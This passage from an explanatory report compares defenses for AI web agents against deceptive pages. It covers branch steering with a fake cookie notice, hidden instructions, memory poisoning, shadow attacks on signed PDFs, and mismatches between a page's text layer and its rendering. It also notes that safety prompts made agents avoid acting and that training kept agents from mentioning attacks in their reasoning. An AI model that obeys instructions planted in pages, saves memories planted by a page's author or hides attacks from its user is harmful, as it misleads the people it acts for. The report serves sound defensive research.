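| Training and prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training roughly halved the attack success rate on VisualWebArena, and about three-quarters of that improvement came from the final stage. Task completion on unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, which Liu and colleagues overstate as doubling. The difference is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The safety prompt alone stopped more attacks than training did, but the agent often avoided acting at all. Combining the prompt with training gave the lowest attack success rates.

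All these attacks tried to extract private information, and the researchers leave misinformation to future work. An agent can learn that a request for a password has nothing to do with its task, but it needs to read the total on an invoice, so training it to ignore distractions would not help it recognise a false total. The second stage may also make an agent less likely to warn its user, because it teaches the agent never to mention an attack in its reasoning.

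### A fake cookie notice

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to limit what a deceptive page could do by separating planning from perception. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before the agent opens a page. The plan includes branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice appearing. A separate perception model looks at the screen and supplies information the plan needs, such as the position of a button, but it can't change the plan.

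A page can still mislead the perception model, which may then send the agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan. The researchers call this branch steering. They demonstrated it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Nearly every web-browsing plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent would click the advertisement and open the attacker's site.

They tested two checks that might catch this. One asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether the DOM was consistent with what the perception model had found in the screenshot. The other showed GPT-5 the screenshot and asked whether the perception model's answer made sense.

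The DOM check helped with ordinary Google banners, where the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link. Google's code labels the space as an advertisement, so the checking model could tell from the DOM that the supposed cookie notice was in the wrong place. The check failed when the advertisement contained its own HTML, because the attacker then controlled what the model read in the DOM. The check compared the same two channels in both cases, so the result depended on who had written the evidence.

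The second-model check also did not reliably distinguish fake notices from genuine ones. The DOM check caught six of ten attacks that used the simpler banners, and the second-model check caught five of ten that used HTML. A deceptively altered image also got past both checks, even with settings that favoured security and caused many false alarms.

False alarms were already common in checks tuned only for deceptive advertisements. On 17 honest tasks, with up to five attempts at each, the DOM check raised a false alarm on four and the second-model check on three. Each check wrongly stopped three of the eight Chrome tasks by flagging genuine cookie notices as fake. The DOM check's other false alarm flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay. Foerster and colleagues report that broader checks would catch more kinds of attack but make the agent considerably less useful.

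Three out of eight tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Even so, at anything like the observed rate, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks, as they did for the detectors in section six. The checks also raised the model fees for the 17 tasks, from $5.40 with only the isolated planner to $11.57 with the DOM check and $18.37 with the second-model check.

### A second reader is not a second source

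GPT-5 and the perception model came from different companies, a sensible precaution that should make them less likely to misread a page in the same way. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer. Even two models with unrelated errors would agree on the fraudulent invoice, since both would correctly read $7,250.

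A model may also be more likely to accept a second model's error if it was already inclined to make the same one. Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested 12 models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* and found that a suggested answer persuaded them more when they already considered it likely. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. A model that was prone to answering 137 could take the calculator's error as confirmation.

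A model may also notice that an answer is false and still use it. On some logic problems, models that could correctly identify an answer as invalid still used it 93% to 100% of the time. A warning from a checking model could fail in the same way if the agent only receives it as more text to consider. It is safer for separate software to stop the action, as the gate in section seven does.

### What the isolated planner still guarantees

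Foerster and colleagues' redundancy checks failed, but the isolated planner still limits the damage. The agent can take only the actions that the planner wrote, and the page can't change their order or the conditions for taking them. If the user asked for a weather forecast and the plan has no step for sending email, a web page can't make the agent send an email.

The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on the plan. Getting the agent to open a malicious site may require only one false answer from the perception model, because many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. Stealing money requires a plan that already includes a payment and a user who is logged in to the payment service. The attacker must also deceive the perception model about both the recipient and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads the data and sends something elsewhere.

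Since the full plan exists before the agent starts, a person or another program can also check it for actions the user didn't want. But the guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, not whether the information it uses is true. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the plan tells the agent to read the total and pay it, so the agent could follow the plan perfectly and still pay $7,250.

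Isolation also reduces what the agent can do. Foerster and colleagues tested their system on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. With the isolated planner, the same model completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a web page, for example, the planner can't write the steps without reading the page.

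### Evidence the page's author cannot write

A channel is independent of a page if the page's author cannot write to it. The gate in section seven relied only on independent channels: the user's instruction, the browser's record of the site's origin, and separately held lists, such as a list of approved payees. Independence also depends on who the attacker is. Google's advertisement label was independent evidence about the advertiser who supplied a picture, but it wouldn't have been if the attacker had controlled Google's code.

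An agent often can't tell whether content is trustworthy from the site's origin alone. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shop can serve its own prices, strangers' reviews and a customer's private information from one origin. If an agent trusts everything from that origin, a malicious review could trigger a purchase, but if it trusts nothing, it has to ask the user to approve every important action.

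The system combines the user's list of trusted sites with labels from those sites' operators, which mark which parts of each page are trustworthy and who may see them. The software hides untrusted text from the agent's main model and asks the user before taking an action that might let that text affect the user's account. The labels are part of the page, but a customer writing a review can't change them.

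In tests on 28 purpose-built websites, the system blocked all 56 attacks and completed 67% to 86% of honest tasks, depending on the model. Zverev and colleagues assumed the worst case by letting the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. However, the result depends on correct labels, and the system trusts unlabelled content on an approved site by default. A shop that forgot to label its reviews would therefore give every reviewer the shop's level of trust.

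Browsers could supply some of this information without the site's help. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element on a page. Browsers ordinarily treat anything a third-party script adds to the main page as the site's own, so on 1,270 real pages they attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. INTACT uses its more detailed record to identify third-party content, and asks for the user's consent before the agent acts on it. It also shows the model one element at a time, so that an advertisement's text can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button.

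On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. Those that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for consent, which a careless user might still approve. INTACT's recording code runs alongside the page's scripts, so Iqbal has to assume that those scripts don't tamper with it. Building the recorder into the browser would remove the need for that assumption and make the evidence more independent.

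Agents that work outside the browser may lose even the record of where content came from. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a study of Android agents, found that the accessibility information it examined preserved an element's text and role but not the web address of its source document. An agent relying on this information could read the fraudulent invoice without knowing which site had supplied it.

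Knowing the origin would not protect the agent in this example, because the fraudster controls the supplier's real website. Zverev's and Iqbal's systems would not help much either, as both treat the operators of legitimate sites as trustworthy. A list of approved payees would reveal a changed account number, however many times the page repeated it. But if the fraudster changed only the total, the list would not reveal the change. The agent would need evidence about the amount, such as the company's own purchase order or an instruction from the user to pay $1,250.

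If the purchase order also listed $7,250, the agent would have good reason to be more confident. Suppose a purchase order is nine times as likely to match a true total as a false one, and its errors are unrelated to the website's. The agent could then multiply the odds by nine, raising the probability from 90% to 98.8%. It reached the same figure by mistake when it counted the DOM as a second source.

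Outside records can lose their independence too. If an employee updates the approved payee list by copying account details from incoming invoices, a fraudster can put a false account number in one invoice, and the next invoice with that number will match the list. The list and the invoice may be stored in different systems, but they match because the fraudster supplied the number in both.

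## Arguments for trusting the rendering, the text or neither

The company in section eight could check its invoice against a purchase order. For most documents, an agent has no outside record, so it has to decide how far to rely on the rendered page, the machine-readable text or both. Designers of digital signatures, search engines and accessibility standards have faced similar choices, and their rules help to test the arguments for each option.

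### Three questions about one payment

"Trust" can refer to three different questions, which the invoice from section one helps to separate.

| Question | On the invoice |
|---|---|
| What does the document say? | Does the supplier ask for $1,250 or $7,250? |
| What will the action do? | How much money will leave the account, and who will receive it? |
| Who has authorised it? | Has someone entitled to spend the company's money agreed to this payment? |

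An agent may need to know what a page shows, what its form will submit and whether the company approved the payment, and it can get one of these right and another wrong. It might correctly read $1,250 from the page but submit a payment form that already contains $7,250. Or it might read and submit the right amount for an order that nobody at the company approved. An argument for trusting the rendering or the text on one of these questions may therefore have no bearing on the other two.

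### Trusting what people see

The argument for trusting the rendering has four steps:

1. People learn what a document says by looking at it.
2. When they agree to a document, they agree to what they saw.
3. An agent acts for people, so it should act on the document as they understood it.
4. If the page and the text differ, the agent should therefore follow the page.

Similar reasoning has influenced the design of digital signatures. A digital signature is calculated from a file's exact contents and lets others check who signed the file and whether the signed part has changed. The signer, however, sees the file as it is displayed on a screen. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system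 based on the same idea, which adds a person's signature only with their consent and only to a document they can see.

The web standards organisation W3C gives similar advice in its standard for signing XML, a format for structured data. A signature meant to express consent should protect what the signer saw as exactly as is practical. One method is to sign an image of the screen, but other software may have trouble using the image. W3C therefore also suggests signing the data together with the style sheets and other information that determine how it looks. An agent could adapt the first method by saving a screenshot of what its user approved.

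The first step of the argument does not hold for everyone, because blind people often learn what a document says from a screen reader. W3C allows for this by counting anything presented through sight, sound or other media as "seen". In the contract from section two, a sighted lawyer would read "Maryland", while one using a screen reader would probably hear "Delaware". A defender of the rendering could reply that an agent should trust whichever version its own user received. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if the two lawyers represent opposite sides.

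Renderings also vary. Švéda (2002) warned that the settings of a viewer or word processor can dramatically change a document's appearance, so users can't be sure that they are signing only what is on the screen. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the original principle "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the file's bits, only one possible representation of them. They propose a different requirement:

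F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

The signer's software displays a document as F_S(doc), and the software of someone checking the signature displays it as F_V(doc). The two displays must have the same meaning, written F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc), for anyone who checks the signature, at any later time and on any system, but they don't have to look identical. In Lioy and colleagues' example, a faxed order remains valid even if the copy is poor, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

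This requirement allows for harmless variation, but nobody can test a document in every present and future viewer. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) showed how the requirement can fail. An attacker prepares a PDF containing content that the signer can't see. After the signer reviews and signs it, the attacker changes the file to reveal that content. The next reader sees a document that the signer never saw, with a signature that still appears valid.

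The attacks worked in 16 of the 29 PDF viewers tested, including Adobe Acrobat. Viewers can't reject every change made after signing, because a second party may need to sign or a reviewer may need to comment. Mainka and colleagues reported the problems to the vendors, so the results describe the viewers as they were when tested. But they show why a page on an agent's screen is only indirect evidence of what someone else saw and agreed to.

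The most serious objection is that nobody may have looked at the rendered page. If an invoice arrives overnight and the agent pays it before morning, nobody at the company has seen the page or agreed to what it shows. The supplier's staff may not have looked either, if their billing software generated and sent it. A defender can reply that an auditor will probably check the page later, so an agent that follows it makes mistakes that people can find. This is a good reason to prefer the page when deciding what the invoice says, but it doesn't mean that anyone has approved it.

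### Trusting what software reads

The argument for trusting the text is that an agent acts through software, which responds to stored characters regardless of how they look on the screen. A browser follows a link's stored address, and a computer runs the characters in a command. An agent should therefore check those characters to know what its action will do.

This argument is convincing for links and commands but much less so for the invoice. The bank will transfer whatever amount the agent enters in the payment form and will never read the PDF's text layer, so the $7,250 in that layer doesn't determine what gets paid. It is only one version of the supplier's request, and the argument is no reason to prefer it to the amount on the rendered page. Even a link can have several texts, including its visible words, its screen-reader label and its address, but only the address determines where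 it leads.

An agent also needs to act on the same version that it checked. W3C gives the example of a program that converts lower-case letters to capitals before checking a signature. An attacker could change the case of a letter without invalidating the signature. If a second program then read the original file and distinguished capitals from lower-case letters, it might select a different part of the document. W3C recommends acting on the converted version, because the signature covers that version. An agent that checked an address using OCR and then clicked the stored link would make the same mistake.

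The main objection to trusting the text is that its author can write anything in it and users can't normally inspect it. The text's exactness doesn't solve this problem. In Mainka and colleagues' attacks, the signature correctly confirmed that the signed bytes were unchanged, even though the document now looked different to readers.

The text usually deserves less trust than the page as evidence of what a document says, unless the author wrote it for people who can't see the page. A dishonest author can put a false total on the page too, but anyone who opens the invoice may notice it, while probably only the agent will see one in the text layer. Honest authors are also more likely to proofread the page. Defenders of the text are right, though, that software can search and compare text more reliably than images.

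When a button or other control has visible words, accessibility rules require its machine-readable text to follow them. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, distinguishes a control's label, which the user sees, from its name, which software receives. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)*, the name must contain the visible text so that people who control a computer by voice can say the words they see and have the software recognise them.

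### Stopping when they disagree

An agent could trust neither version and instead stop and ask the user whenever they disagree. The argument is that in a document written in good faith, the rendered page and the text usually match on anything important. When they conflict, at least one is wrong, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the document. A wrong guess could cost thousands of dollars, while the user might need only a minute to answer a question.

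Search engines have long had to decide which disagreements are dishonest. Google prohibits cloaking, which means showing different content to users and search engines to manipulate rankings and mislead users. It also prohibits text hidden solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background. But it allows collapsed panels, slideshows, tooltips and hidden text meant to help people who use screen readers. It also allows paywalls if Google can see the full content that subscribers see.

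These rules depend on a site's purpose, which makes them hard for an agent to copy. A site might place text off-screen to help blind visitors or to deceive a search engine. Google can send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and its penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the results. An agent may see a document only once and have to decide immediately whether to pay. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the site's owner is dishonest, because hackers often use cloaking to hide their changes from the owner.

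Accessibility standards offer a simpler test that doesn't require guessing anyone's purpose. W3C's *Technique G208* checks whether a control's name contains the same letters as its visible label, in the same order. For example, a button that shows "Send" but has the name "Send Mail" passes. The button from section one, which shows "Pay now" but has the name "Continue", would fail.

This test could help an agent ignore many harmless differences, but it was designed to help people use websites, not to detect fraud. A button that shows "Approve" would pass even if its machine-readable name were "Approve all future invoices". In section one's terms, the test checks that the text is complete but not that it is sound. To detect deception, software would also need to check what the hidden words add.

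For PDFs, Liu and Ming similarly argue that the page and the extracted text don't always have to match. They want the ingestion pipeline to decide which differences are legitimate and to block changes that nobody has audited. This partly answers the objection that legitimate differences are common, although someone still has to write the rules for identifying them.

The other objection is that constant questions wear users down. A simple formula shows why this matters:

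expected benefit of asking = r × p × L

Here r is the probability that the user will read the question carefully enough to catch an error, p is the probability that the agent would otherwise make a costly mistake, and L is the loss from that mistake. On the invoice, L is $6,000, the difference between the two totals. If p is 1% and the user always reads carefully, asking saves $60 on average, so the agent should ask if answering takes $5 of the user's time.

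Now suppose the agent has asked so many pointless questions that the user reads only one in twenty carefully. The expected benefit of asking falls to $3, which is less than the cost. Each unnecessary question can therefore make later ones less useful, including any about real fraud.

The best reply is that the agent should ask only when a disagreement affects its action, which is the rule the gate in section seven applies. For the misspelled "descripton", L is zero, so the agent has no reason to interrupt anyone. Naming the discrepancy can also help, because "The page shows $1,250, but the file's text has $7,250" gives a bookkeeper something to check, unlike a general warning about a suspicious document.

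Even if the agent asks a well-chosen question, the user may not know the answer. Someone who can alter one version of a document could also repeatedly stop the agent from working by creating disagreements. If an attacker has put the same false total in both versions, as in section eight, the agent has no disagreement to ask about.

### Letting neither version authorise anything

The last position concerns permission. It doesn't require the agent to decide which version is accurate:

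1. Whoever writes a document can usually control both its page and its text.
2. Only certain people can authorise an agent's action, such as its user or the user's employer.
3. The author of a document that the agent happens to read is usually not one of them.
4. Nothing in the document, visible or hidden, can therefore authorise an action by itself.

On this view, an instruction doesn't gain authority by being visible. An agent has no more reason to obey a visible instruction on an invoice to pay immediately than the same instruction hidden in white text. Rules against hidden text wouldn't catch the visible instruction, even though an agent might obey it.

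Bing's rules for websites also reflect this idea. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024), Bing prohibited content that attempts prompt injection against its language models and said it might demote or remove offending sites. The rule applied whether or not the content was hidden. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing later expanded the rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation.

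Google, by contrast, clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. PPC Land notes that this introduced no new rules. Both companies' policies can discourage manipulation, but an agent may still read an offending page before either company finds it.

The strongest objection is that an agent still has to read facts from somewhere. A user who says "pay this invoice" has authorised a payment without giving an amount. If the agent takes $7,250 from the text layer, the document determines how much the company pays, even though the authorisation came from the user.

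A defender can reply that the user grants the permission and the invoice only fills in a detail. The company can also limit the acceptable details. If it allows the agent to pay approved suppliers up to $2,000 without further approval, the agent can pay $1,250 but not $7,250. However, the limit would still allow a false total of $1,900. Such limits reduce the possible loss, but they don't establish what the company owes. The agent still needs to interpret the invoice or find evidence elsewhere.

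Some documents do exist to authorise actions, such as a purchase order that a manager signs so that other people, or an agent, can act on it. The order's authority comes from the manager rather than from its wording, so the agent has to check that the signature is genuine and that the manager is allowed to approve the purchase. Mainka and colleagues' attacks add another difficulty, because a genuine signature might accompany content that the manager never saw.

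A user can also give a page authority by telling an agent to follow its installation instructions. That authority reasonably covers the ordinary steps of installing the program, but not an instruction to email the user's passwords to the author, whether that instruction is visible or hidden.

### Six hard cases

The table shows what an agent would probably do if it followed only one of these positions.

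| Case | Trust the rendering | Trust the text | Stop and ask | Neither authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment link with a look-alike letter | Mistakes the destination for the familiar site | Identifies the destination, but not what the user thought it was | Asks, if it detects the look-alike | Pays only if the user or an approved list independently confirms the exact address |
| A contract that shows Maryland but whose text says Delaware | Reports Maryland | Reports Delaware | Reports both and asks | Doesn't settle which state to report |
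| A scanned invoice whose text layer has the wrong total | Reads the correct $1,250 | Reads the wrong $7,250 | Interrupts an honest payment | Requires approval, but doesn't settle the amount |
| A photograph with a description for blind users | Sees the photograph but loses the description | Gets the description but can't check it | May ask a needless question | Can use the description as information |
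| A hidden instruction to an AI agent | Usually never receives it | Receives it and may obey | Stops, even if the instruction is harmless | Can read and report it, but doesn't obey |
| A redacted file with the original text underneath | Respects the redaction | Reads the covered text | May reveal the text by asking about it | Doesn't treat access to the text as permission to share it |

A browser draws a link's name from its stored characters, whereas OCR software produces a scan's text from its image. An agent that knows which version came from the other can often prefer the original, which is the stored characters for the link and the image for the scan. It should be careful when inferring which came first, because a fraudster could make an altered text layer look like ordinary OCR output.

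The contract has no such obvious original. If both parties read the page, "Maryland" is better evidence of what they agreed. If one party used a screen reader and heard "Delaware", they may never have agreed on the same state. A lawyer reading the contract for the first time can't resolve this, so asking them to choose would achieve little. A useful assistant would report both states and suggest confirming the term with the other party.

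A photograph and its text description normally differ. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* requires a text alternative to serve "the equivalent purpose", which it can do without repeating words from the image. A good description might name people whom a viewer couldn't otherwise identify. But if a chart shows falling sales and is described as showing a rise, the description fails that purpose. An agent should mention the contradiction if asked about sales, but can ignore it if asked for the company's address.

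Trusting the rendering seems the safest response to a hidden instruction, but faint text can still reach an agent through a screenshot, and an agent that never receives the instruction can't warn its user about it. An agent that doesn't let the document authorise anything can safely read the instruction and report it, but only if that rule covers every action that matters.

It is easy to overlook that saving something to an assistant's memory may need the user's permission. Microsoft (2026) lists instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages as one way to manipulate what an assistant remembers. In the trend Microsoft observed, the instructions came instead from links that opened an assistant with a prewritten prompt. With either method, a false memory that a certain supplier is trustworthy could influence a payment weeks later, when the user is no longer looking at the source. If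 a rule required permission for payments and emails but not for changes to memory, the assistant could save that false memory without asking.

Redacted files are unusual because their hidden text may be completely true. Suppose an office covers a witness's name with a black box in a PDF but leaves the name in the file. Liu and Ming tested a similar case, in which an opaque shape covered some text, and nine of the ten tools that can both display a page and extract its text still extracted the covered words. The text is a better guide than the page to what the original document said, but the office probably meant to release only what the page shows.

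The agent's next step depends on its user. An employee preparing to publish the file needs to know that the redaction failed, while someone who has received it may have no right to learn the name. The agent can warn either of them without repeating the name. But if the name must not reach an outside AI company, a warning comes too late, because the ingestion pipeline has already sent the name there. The office would have to remove the covered text before uploading the file.
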